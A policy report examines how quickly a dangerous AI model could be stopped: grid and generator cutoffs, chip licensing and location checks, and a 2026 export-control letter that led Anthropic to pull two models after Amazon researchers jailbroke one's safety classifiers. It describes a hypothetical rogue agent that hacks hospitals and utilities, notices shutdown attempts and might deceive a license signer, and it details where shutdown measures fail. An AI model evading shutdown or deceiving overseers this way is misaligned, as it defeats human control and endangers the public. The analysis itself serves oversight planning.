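They base their case on a moderately dangerous system running on machines that somebody has located, rather than on a catastrophe, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles. One example is a hypothetical cyber agent that a mid-sized firm runs in a shared data center. The agent breaks into hospitals and utilities, collects payments disguised as consulting fees, and creates new accounts under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach.

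In a shared data center, the landlord can switch off one room, but the utility can usually disconnect only the whole building, including tenants who have nothing to do with the agent. The white paper lists five reasons a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Knowing the address would resolve only the first of these three.

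### What happens when the grid supply stops

When grid power to a conventional data center is cut, batteries take over at once and the servers keep running. The batteries need to last only a few minutes, because diesel generators start automatically and usually take over within a minute. The data center can then run until its fuel runs out. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for one to three days.

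Fuel deliveries can extend this. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a data center that draws 100 megawatts would need:

100,000 kW × 0.27 liters = 27,000 liters an hour, or about 650,000 liters a day

That is more than 20 tanker trucks a day. Police could turn the trucks back, but with two days of fuel in the tanks, the machines would run for another 48 hours. Meanwhile, the switch to generators would warn anyone watching, possibly including the agent, that somebody was trying to stop it.

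To stop the servers immediately, someone also has to disconnect the batteries and generators. Many data centers have an emergency button for this, but it is inside the building. A person who can reach it can probably switch off the right servers without the utility's help.

Some AI clusters lack this protection. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Fairwater site near Atlanta relied on a dependable grid supply and had no generators or backup batteries for its GPUs. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported the same year that Meta was building tent-like data centers with no visible diesel generators. Omitting backup makes financial sense for training, since a run can restart from a checkpoint and an occasional outage may cost less than hundreds of megawatts of backup power. At such a site, opening a breaker would stop the chips almost instantly. Storage and network equipment may still have backup,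 so the checkpoints would probably survive.

Cutting grid power is therefore a better way to stop a large training run than a deployed model. Customers expect a deployed model to be available all the time, so its operator has more reason to pay for backup power, and copies of the model often run elsewhere. Unfortunately, the white paper's scenario involves an agent that is already deployed.

### What happened in Northern Virginia

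Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and large groups of them have abruptly disconnected from the grid at least three times since 2024. Their own equipment switched them to backup power in response to brief voltage disturbances, without anyone ordering it.

On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line led to six voltage dips in less than 90 seconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-center demand dropped off the grid. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, some of the equipment was set to switch to backup power after three disturbances within a minute and stay there until staff reconnected it by hand. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, counts another event of about the same size in February 2025.

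The largest came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another line out of service. A first group of data centers, drawing 2,970 megawatts, moved to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which drove a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, off the grid. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the two groups combined, though some early reports put it closer to 3,000. PJM says demand across its system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts.

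These events show that disconnecting a data center from the grid is physically easy and does not stop its computers. The 2024 event also shows that a data center may stay disconnected, running its servers on generators, until somebody decides to reconnect it.

PJM reported that the disturbance had no significant effect on reliability. Its operators reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC's standards allow. Owens, who founded a company that provides data on energy and AI, notes that sensors nevertheless picked up the disturbance across the Eastern Interconnection, the network that serves most of eastern North America.

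A deliberate cut to one site would normally be much smaller, and PJM could prepare for it by lowering generation at the same time. Damage to the grid is therefore a weak objection to disconnecting one data center. It is a stronger objection to disconnecting dozens at once, because the second group in July disconnected only after the loss of the first had disturbed the voltage.

Federal regulators are now trying to keep data centers connected to the grid. On July 16, six days before the largest event, they ordered NERC to write binding rules for data centers and similar users. The first are due by December 31, 2026. Rules on staying connected through brief disturbances should follow in 2027, according to PJM. Those rules would make accidental disconnections rarer, but they wouldn't give anyone a way to cut the power during an emergency inside a data center.

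### Data centers with their own power plants

Some planned data centers won't have a grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes an off-grid site that Amazon is developing in West Texas with 7.6 gigawatts of gas-fired power, twice the demand that vanished in Virginia in July. About 30 miles away, Microsoft and Chevron are developing another off-grid site of roughly 2 gigawatts. Neither is finished, and projects of this size often shrink.

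Other sites combine grid power with their own generation. An article in the AI Incident Database says that Colossus, the data center in Memphis where xAI trained its Grok models, and two neighboring sites would together need nearly 2 gigawatts. xAI brought in gas turbines to start Colossus before the grid could supply enough power, and in 2025 the county allowed it to run 15 of them, with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. Cutting grid power to a site like this might force the operator to turn off some of the chips, but an operator that refused to halt a model could give that model the remaining power.

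*Power First* (Vincent, 2026) describes on-site generation changing from a backup into a permanent source of power. A utility can't shut down a data center that generates its own power, but the gas supplier may be able to. A large gas plant can't store much gas on site, so closing the pipeline valve would probably stop the plant sooner than cutting grid power would stop a data center with diesel backup. Some turbines can also burn diesel, which would give the operator more time. The supplier would also need a lawful reason to close the valve.

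### Who may order a disconnection

Several bodies can have a customer cut off from the grid, but lawmakers designed their powers for problems with electricity.

| Who | What they can do | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Disconnect a customer | Unpaid bills, tampering, unsafe equipment |
| Grid operator | Tell utilities to cut demand | A shortage or fault that threatens the grid |
| State utility commission | Set the rules for disconnection and decide disputes | A complaint or formal proceeding |
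| US Department of Energy | Order power plants to run and electricity to flow | A shortage or similar emergency |
| President, with the Department of Energy | Order measures that protect the grid | An attack on the grid or a severe solar storm |

Utilities control the breakers and could cut power in minutes. But they have a legal duty to serve their customers, and wrongly disconnecting a large data center could be very expensive. Texas rules allow disconnection without notice for a "known dangerous condition". That presumably means hazards like exposed wiring, so a utility would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on the rule to stop an AI training run or deployment.

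The Department of Energy is the obvious federal agency to order a cutoff, but its emergency powers under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act are for supplying electricity. When demand suddenly rises or electricity runs short, the department can require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". The section mentions no power to withhold electricity from a customer who has become dangerous for reasons unrelated to the electricity supply.

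The Department of Energy has used this section repeatedly in 2026 to take data centers off the grid temporarily. Utility Dive reported that PJM requested such an order on Sunday, May 17, and received it on Monday. The department issued the July order, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), on the same day as the request. It let PJM direct large users to run their backup generators as a last resort before cutting off ordinary customers, but exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centers and similar facilities.

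So the federal government can decide in a day, if the law applies and a grid operator has already prepared the request. But these orders are meant to free up electricity for others while the data centers keep running on their own backup power. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. That reserve is useful in a shortage, but it makes it harder to stop a model by cutting grid power.

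An administration might stretch the law. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, argue that the Trump administration has already used powers meant for war and sudden emergencies to keep utilities from retiring old coal plants. Section 202(c) also covers emergencies from "other causes", which a government lawyer could cite. A utility that received such an order about a rogue AI might well obey before any court ruled on whether the order was legal. That could be fast, but a utility that doubted the order could wait for a judge, so the procedure isn't reliable.

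The grid-protection power in the last row of the table, which Congress created in 2015, comes closer to the white paper's scenario. It lets the Department of Energy act without a hearing once the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing. An agent that had broken into utilities and was about to disrupt them might create such an emergency, though lawyers could dispute whether software can commit the "malicious act" that the law requires. The power would not cover an agent that attacked only hospitals.

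Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that if companies won't act, the realistic route is through the courts. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), this is because the rules don't account for the possibility that activity inside one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. Their conclusion seems right for most cases, though possibly not for an agent that attacks the grid itself.

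### The remote switches in Texas

Texas is requiring some of the missing equipment, though to manage grid emergencies rather than to halt AI. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers users that draw at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect after December 31, 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off remotely when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders emergency cuts in demand. News reports soon called this a kill switch for data centers.

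The bill also covers large users whose backup generators can meet at least half of their demand. ERCOT can have the utility tell them to run those generators or use less power, after reasonable notice and once it has exhausted most of its other tools. As with the federal orders, a data center can comply and keep every chip running.

The remote switch would work just as well against a rogue AI as against a power shortage, but the law lets ERCOT use it only when the grid is short of power. The Texas legislature could amend the law to allow its use in an AI emergency too. That would probably be the quickest legal fix anywhere in the country, because every new large site would already have the hardware. The amendment would have to specify who may declare the emergency and on what evidence, and it would have to address backup generators. It would not help with an off-grid site such as Amazon's,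 which has no utility connection to switch off.

### When the power really did go off

Fires and other accidents show what happens when a data center loses all its power, including the backup, and how slow disconnecting a building can be even when its owner wants it done. When a data center of the French company OVHcloud burned in Strasbourg in March 2021, firefighters needed about three hours to cut the electricity. The building had no single cutoff for all its power sources.

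How long a service then stays down depends mostly on preparation. In October 2022, a battery fire broke out at a South Korean data center housing about 32,000 servers for Kakao, the company behind the country's main messaging app. The operator cut power to the whole building so that firefighters could use water. Kakao had other data centers, but some of the tools for moving its services ran only in the burning one, and it took more than 127 hours to restore everything. The South Korean government fared worse in September 2025, when a fire at its data center in Daejeon took 647 systems offline and fewer than one in five were back after a week.

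CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, had a backup site when cooling failed at its data center near Chicago in November 2025. It chose not to switch because it expected a short interruption, and trading stopped for about ten hours. In March 2026, drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. At one of them, the fire department shut off both the grid supply and the generators, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

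None of these services was a frontier model, which could take more or less time to recover than they did. An unprepared developer might need days to recover from the loss of a site, which would make a power cut more effective than one would expect from the number of spare data centers. A developer that already serves its model from several regions could redirect requests within minutes. CME's customers had to wait for a decision, but an agent that had prepared for a shutdown might not need to wait for anyone's.

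### Power as a last resort

The case for keeping electricity on the list is that a breaker works no matter what software is running. The person who opens it needs no password and doesn't have to understand the model. A developer's own shutdown tools may be useless if an agent has taken them over, but the agent can't send current through a disconnected cable. This matters most in situation C, when nobody can trust the developer's systems.

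That advantage is smaller if the utility operates the breaker remotely, because the utility's control room also runs on computers, and the hypothetical agent in the white paper has broken into utilities. Sending a technician to the substation would avoid this risk, but travel takes time. Such visits need planning, because the technician must know which switch feeds the data center and how to check that an order is genuine.

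Another objection is that cutting the power would also cut off everyone else who depends on the site. The forum post *Un-unpluggability* treats being hard to shut down as a property of how a system fits into the society around it. In this sense, a data center that hosts hospital records along with a rogue agent is hard to unplug even if the breaker works. Officials would hesitate, and they would be right to look for a narrower option first.

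For a training cluster with no backup power for its chips and no other tenants, these objections mostly don't apply. The site is easy to find, the chips stop as soon as the power does, and a false alarm does the developer little more harm than an ordinary outage would. A government that wanted to be able to cut the power could start with such clusters, by agreeing with the utility in advance on who may give the order and how to confirm it. For a model that customers use, the government would also have to find every site and shut down the generators at each one, which would require people inside the buildings anyway.

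## Can chip makers switch off chips they have already sold?

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, says it can't switch off a chip after selling it. It can stop selling new ones, but this takes months to have much effect and doesn't stop a model that is already training or in use. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless somebody keeps renewing a license. No US law requires such chips, and the chip-security bill now before Congress covers only where chips are located.

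### Stopping the supply of new chips

A training run uses chips that the operator has already installed, so if Nvidia stopped all deliveries today, a run on 100,000 chips would still finish on schedule. Stopping production would take even longer to affect developers. An advanced chip spends several months in manufacturing, packaging and assembly, so finished servers would keep arriving for some time after the factory closed.

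Stopping the supply of new chips limits how large later training runs can be. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites a 2025 forecast that the computing power available for AI would grow tenfold in two years, or about 10% a month. At that rate, a one-month stop would leave the world with 9% less AI computing power than it would otherwise have had, and a one-year stop would leave it with 68% less. The paper proposes a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips, which could delay dangerous AI by decades. A moratorium may be a good way to slow AI development, but it wouldn't help in an emergency.

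Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Taiwan's factories can't make the leading AI chips without these machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Disabling them would also stop production of many phone and computer processors, but AI chips already in data centers would keep running.

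Threatening to stop supply could work faster than stopping it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia already uses its commercial power in this way, by requiring cloud providers to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. A cloud company that needs Nvidia's next chips might switch off a customer within the hour if Nvidia asked. But CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI doesn't include a supplier's request among the grounds for suspension, so CoreWeave would have to choose between breaking that contract and angering its main supplier.

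### Withdrawing spare parts and updates

A chip maker could also refuse to support a cluster that is already running. Meta's report on training Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how long the cluster would last. In 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. If every one of these faults had required a new GPU, the loss would have been:

220 ÷ 16,384 = 1.3% in 54 days, or about 9% a year

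Most large operators keep some spares, so a training run of a few months would hardly be affected. Network equipment and cooling also fail, and chips may fail more often as they age, but a cluster could probably run for a year or more without the chip maker's help, though its capacity would slowly shrink.

Withdrawing software updates would have even less effect at first. The driver, the program through which a server controls its GPUs, keeps working when the maker stops updating it. The operator would miss security fixes and have to solve its own problems, but frontier developers have the engineers to do that. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Buyers presumably wouldn't bother if the machines soon became useless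 without official support.

### What Nvidia can see and do remotely

In summer 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips. Schneier quotes the regulator's claim that US experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips (*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied this in a blog post (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025).

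In its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia says that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." It argues that a built-in switch would give hackers a single point to attack, and that its GPUs also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It cites the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users lost confidence. Nvidia does accept optional software that the customer controls. The company had a commercial reason to deny having a kill switch, though nobody has publicly shown that one exists.

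In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software of this kind, now called Fleet Intelligence. A small program that the customer installs on each server reports the GPUs' temperature, power use, workload and errors to a service that Nvidia runs. By default, the newer chips also undergo a daily integrity check. Each chip signs a report on its internal software, and Nvidia's service compares the report with the expected values. Nvidia supports this check on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

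The program can only read data, so a failed check produces a warning and the chip keeps running. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia couldn't switch off smuggled GPUs even if the software revealed them. Nvidia also writes the software that controls its chips, so it could presumably create an update that disables them. But the operator decides when to install updates, and an operator that refused to halt a model would be very unlikely to install one that disabled its chips.

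Fleet Intelligence can also estimate a chip's location, partly from how long its signals take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a trusted server receives a chip's reply within one millisecond of contacting it, the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The checks can't reliably distinguish neighboring data centers or show who is using a chip.

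On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use the tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. In situation C, where the developer has lost control, the tool might help investigators find the machines running a rogue copy, but somebody else would have to stop those machines.

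### Chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves

Google designs AI chips called TPUs, and Amazon designs its own, called Trainium. Both companies run most of these chips in their own data centers and rent them to customers, so they can stop the chips as any cloud operator can, without a switch inside them. They also know where the chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks the location of its TPUs to protect them from theft.

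This gives Google and Amazon, which both rent machines to Anthropic, more direct control over Anthropic than Nvidia has over any of its customers. They have that control because they own and run the machines, not because they design the chips. If Google sells a TPU to a company that installs it in its own building, Google has about as much control over that chip as Nvidia has over the chips it sells.

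### How a licensed chip would work

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed AI chips that need a valid "operating license" to run, as Axios recounts. Designs vary, but a simple version could work like this:

1. The maker stores a public key in the chip. Whoever has the right to issue licenses keeps the matching private key. This signer could be the maker, a government agency or several parties acting together.
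2. When a license is about to expire, the chip generates a random number. The operator sends this number and the chip's serial number to the signer.
3. The signer returns a license that contains both numbers and a permitted running time. The chip uses the public key to check the signature. The random number prevents the operator from using an old license again.
4. The chip counts down the permitted time. At zero, it refuses to work or slows to a useless speed until it receives a new license.

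The chip must keep its own count because the operator could set back the server's clock. It needs no permanent connection to the signer, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists "offline licensing" among its proposed controls. The paper also suggests capping the number of calculations a chip may perform.

To halt a model, the signer simply stops renewing the licenses of the chips that run it. Each chip then continues until its current license expires. If the signer receives the order immediately, the longest possible halt time is:

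time to notice + time to decide + renewal period

Suppose 100,000 chips have 14-day licenses that all renew at noon on March 1. If the signer decides at noon on March 2 to stop renewing them, the chips run for another 13 days. The longest wait is 14 days, and the average is seven if the decision comes at a random moment. If operators can renew two days early, the longest wait grows to 16 days.

Spreading the renewals evenly over the 14 days would make the halt start sooner. One chip would then expire about every 12 seconds, less than the 20 seconds Meta needed for a training step on a cluster of this size. A run that needs every chip for every step would stall almost at once. But a developer that refused to stop (situation B) could look up the expiry dates, move the run to the 50,000 chips with more than a week left, and train for another seven days at about half the speed.

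OpenAI's agents were active against Hugging Face for less than 58 hours, so a 14-day license would usually expire too late to stop such an attack. A one-day license would expire within 24 hours. But the cluster would also stop if the signing service failed for more than a day, which would cost roughly $8.1 million a day for 100,000 chips. Data centers are almost always online, so daily renewal seems feasible if the signing service has good backups.

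Waiting for even a one-day license to expire is far slower than relying on a cooperative operator that can cut off the machines in minutes. But an unwilling operator can't override the license, and a rogue agent can't forge the signature. An agent might still deceive the signer into renewing, especially if renewals are automatic. The signer also has to know which chips to refuse, since a license doesn't show which model a chip is running.

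### Prototypes and bills

Licensed chips are still mostly an idea. In July 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gave controls built into AI hardware its lowest grade for readiness. Al Ramiah and colleagues agree that hardware changes aren't ready for use. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but that, according to the Center for a New American Security, they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

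Location checks are much further along. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated signal-delay checks on Nvidia's H100s, and Nvidia now offers its own tool.

In 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven colleagues introduced that May, required location checks, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the draft bill prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process. The bill left the question of slowing chips down for a later study.

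The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says trade groups want proof that tracking is used worldwide before they will accept a law that would lead to its worldwide use.

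On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed to attach them. Congress still has to pass the defense bill. The other two bills would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and require US permission to service certain chip-making machines there.

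All three bills are meant to keep technology from China. The Chip Security Act covers chips shipped abroad, so it wouldn't apply to a training run on domestic chips in Texas. Even abroad, it would let officials locate a chip but not switch it off.

### Objections to a built-in lock

A thief who stole the signing key could issue licenses and keep a dangerous model running. Dividing the key among several organizations reduces this risk, because a thief would have to steal from more than one. The thief couldn't use the key to shut down hospitals, because a license only lets a chip run. But someone who blocked the signing service could stop every chip whose license expired during the outage. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure therefore applies to the service as well as the key. Longer licenses would give engineers more time to repair the service, but they would also make a halt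 slower.

Governments could also misuse the power to refuse licenses. A foreign buyer might fear that the US government would shut down its data centers during a trade dispute, and China's reaction to the H20 shows that even the suspicion of an off switch can hurt sales. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so the larger risk is losing buyers in allied countries. Each government could instead license the chips on its own territory. Buyers would probably accept that more readily, but any government could then keep a dangerous model running at home. Buyers could also turn to rival makers whose chips have no lock, which is why the Center for a New American Security wants countries to agree on the same requirement for all advanced AI chips.

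The hardest objection to answer is that millions of chips already in use lack the feature. If every new chip had a lock from January 2027 and computing power grew tenfold over the next two years, chips without one would still provide about a tenth of the total in January 2029. That tenth would equal nearly all the AI computing power in the world today, apart from chips that had worn out, and each of today's frontier developers uses only a fraction of it. In practice the lock would arrive later, because makers would first have to design and test it, and operators who wanted to avoid it could buy up older chips in the meantime.

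## How did a US government letter take two models offline in one evening?

The US Commerce Department took about a day to order Anthropic to block foreigners from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for all its customers in less than five hours. The officials behind the order had no access to the servers, so they relied on Anthropic to obey their letter, which several lawyers think went beyond the department's powers.

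### Amazon's warning

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to block requests that looked like hacking.

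Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

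Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its cloud division sold access to Fable 5. Amazon knew about the jailbreak from its researchers' tests of the model, not from hosting it. Withdrawing Fable 5 from Amazon's cloud would have left the model available elsewhere, but the call to Washington led to a halt everywhere. It isn't clear that Jassy wanted a halt. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

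### Friday's phone calls

On the morning of June 12, Bessent met with the White House chief of staff, the national cyber director and other officials to discuss the model. They had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Politico. Around noon they asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was on the phone within 75 minutes, according to a person close to the company. Over three calls, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. He didn't agree to withdraw the model.

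The two sides disagree about whether he had a choice. A senior White House official described the order as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." A person close to Anthropic said there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. Axios reports that the call setting the deadline took place at 1 p.m. Eastern time, so the deadline passed at 2:30 with the models still online. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at President Trump's direction, told Amodei that a letter was coming, and Anthropic received it at 5:21.

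On either account, Anthropic knew for up to four hours and 21 minutes that the government wanted the models offline, had the means to take them down, and left them running. For those hours this was situation B, a developer that won't stop. Anthropic complied after receiving the letter, a formal order that threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It had the same machines and much the same information as before, so this is good evidence that formal authority can make a halt faster. Still, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and may have feared a long fight with the government as much as the penalties.

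### Where the time went

| Part of the halt time | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | June 9: release | June 11: Jassy tells officials | About 2 days |
| Decide | June 11: Jassy tells officials | June 12, 5:21 p.m.: letter arrives | About a day |
| Carry out: Anthropic announces the suspension | June 12, 5:21 p.m. | 8:50 p.m. | 3 h 29 min |
| Carry out: Amazon's cloud announces the withdrawal | June 12, 5:21 p.m. | 9:26 p.m. | 4 h 5 min |
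| Carry out: users have lost access | June 12, 5:21 p.m. | About 10 p.m. | About 4 h 40 min |

The last three rows overlap. The first row measures time from the release because there was no attack to measure from, and there was nothing to notice if the jailbreak was harmless, as Anthropic maintains.

The 8:50 and 9:26 times come from public status pages, as copied in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). They are the times the companies posted their notices, and access may have been cut off a little earlier or later. Amazon said in its notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, so Amazon was acting on its customer's request rather than overruling it.

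Anthropic probably spent only part of the three and a half hours on technical work, since its leaders also had to read the order and decide what it required. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realizing that the models would have to come down, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The one-day figure also makes the government look a little faster than it was, because officials had a head start. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with such controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. By June 12, officials already had a legal tool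 in mind, and a government that had to find one first would probably need longer.

### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It didn't order a shutdown. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule doesn't count citizens and permanent residents as foreigners, but it does count a Canadian on a student visa in Boston, and it counted many of Anthropic's employees.

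Anthropic could have blocked internet addresses abroad, but that would not have stopped the student in Boston from using the models. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a check that wrongly admitted only one foreigner in a thousand would have led to 100,000 unlicensed exports if 100 million foreigners had tried to use Fable 5. Switching the models off for everybody was the only safe way to comply that evening.

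A narrower halt might have been possible with more time. Two weeks later, the department let named organizations use Mythos 5 again, which required checking organizations rather than individuals. A government that wants a fast halt may have to accept a broad one, because sorting users takes time.

### A letter meant for exports

The department used an "is-informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without a prior hearing for the company or the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

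The letters also avoid most of the government's internal checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026). No interagency review took place in this case. The lack of review makes a one-day decision possible, but also means fewer people could have caught a mistake.

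Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

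### Is using a model an export?

When someone uses Fable 5 over the internet, the weights stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such use is hard to call a release of technology because the user never sees the weights or source code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to a release. Mayer Brown also cites three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would make little sense if the law already covered such access.

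The department could point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers do this. If using a model lets someone copy its abilities, using it may be a kind of release. The Harvard essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes finished programs.

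Rozenshtein considers a different argument, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use hacking tools. On this view, a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, which was the point in dispute. He calls the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." Even if the department may control the models, fear of Chinese and Russian spies does little to explain why it would bar British people from using them.

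No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

These doubts did not slow the halt on the evening of June 12, because Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards. If it had kept the models online, the department would have had to pursue penalties or turn to the cloud companies, and lawyers would have raised all of these objections. The case therefore doesn't show how fast the government could stop a developer that kept resisting.

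### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the threat. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over this would set a standard that would essentially halt all new releases in the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

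Later tests supported the technical part of this argument. Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code that Fable 5 had produced. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

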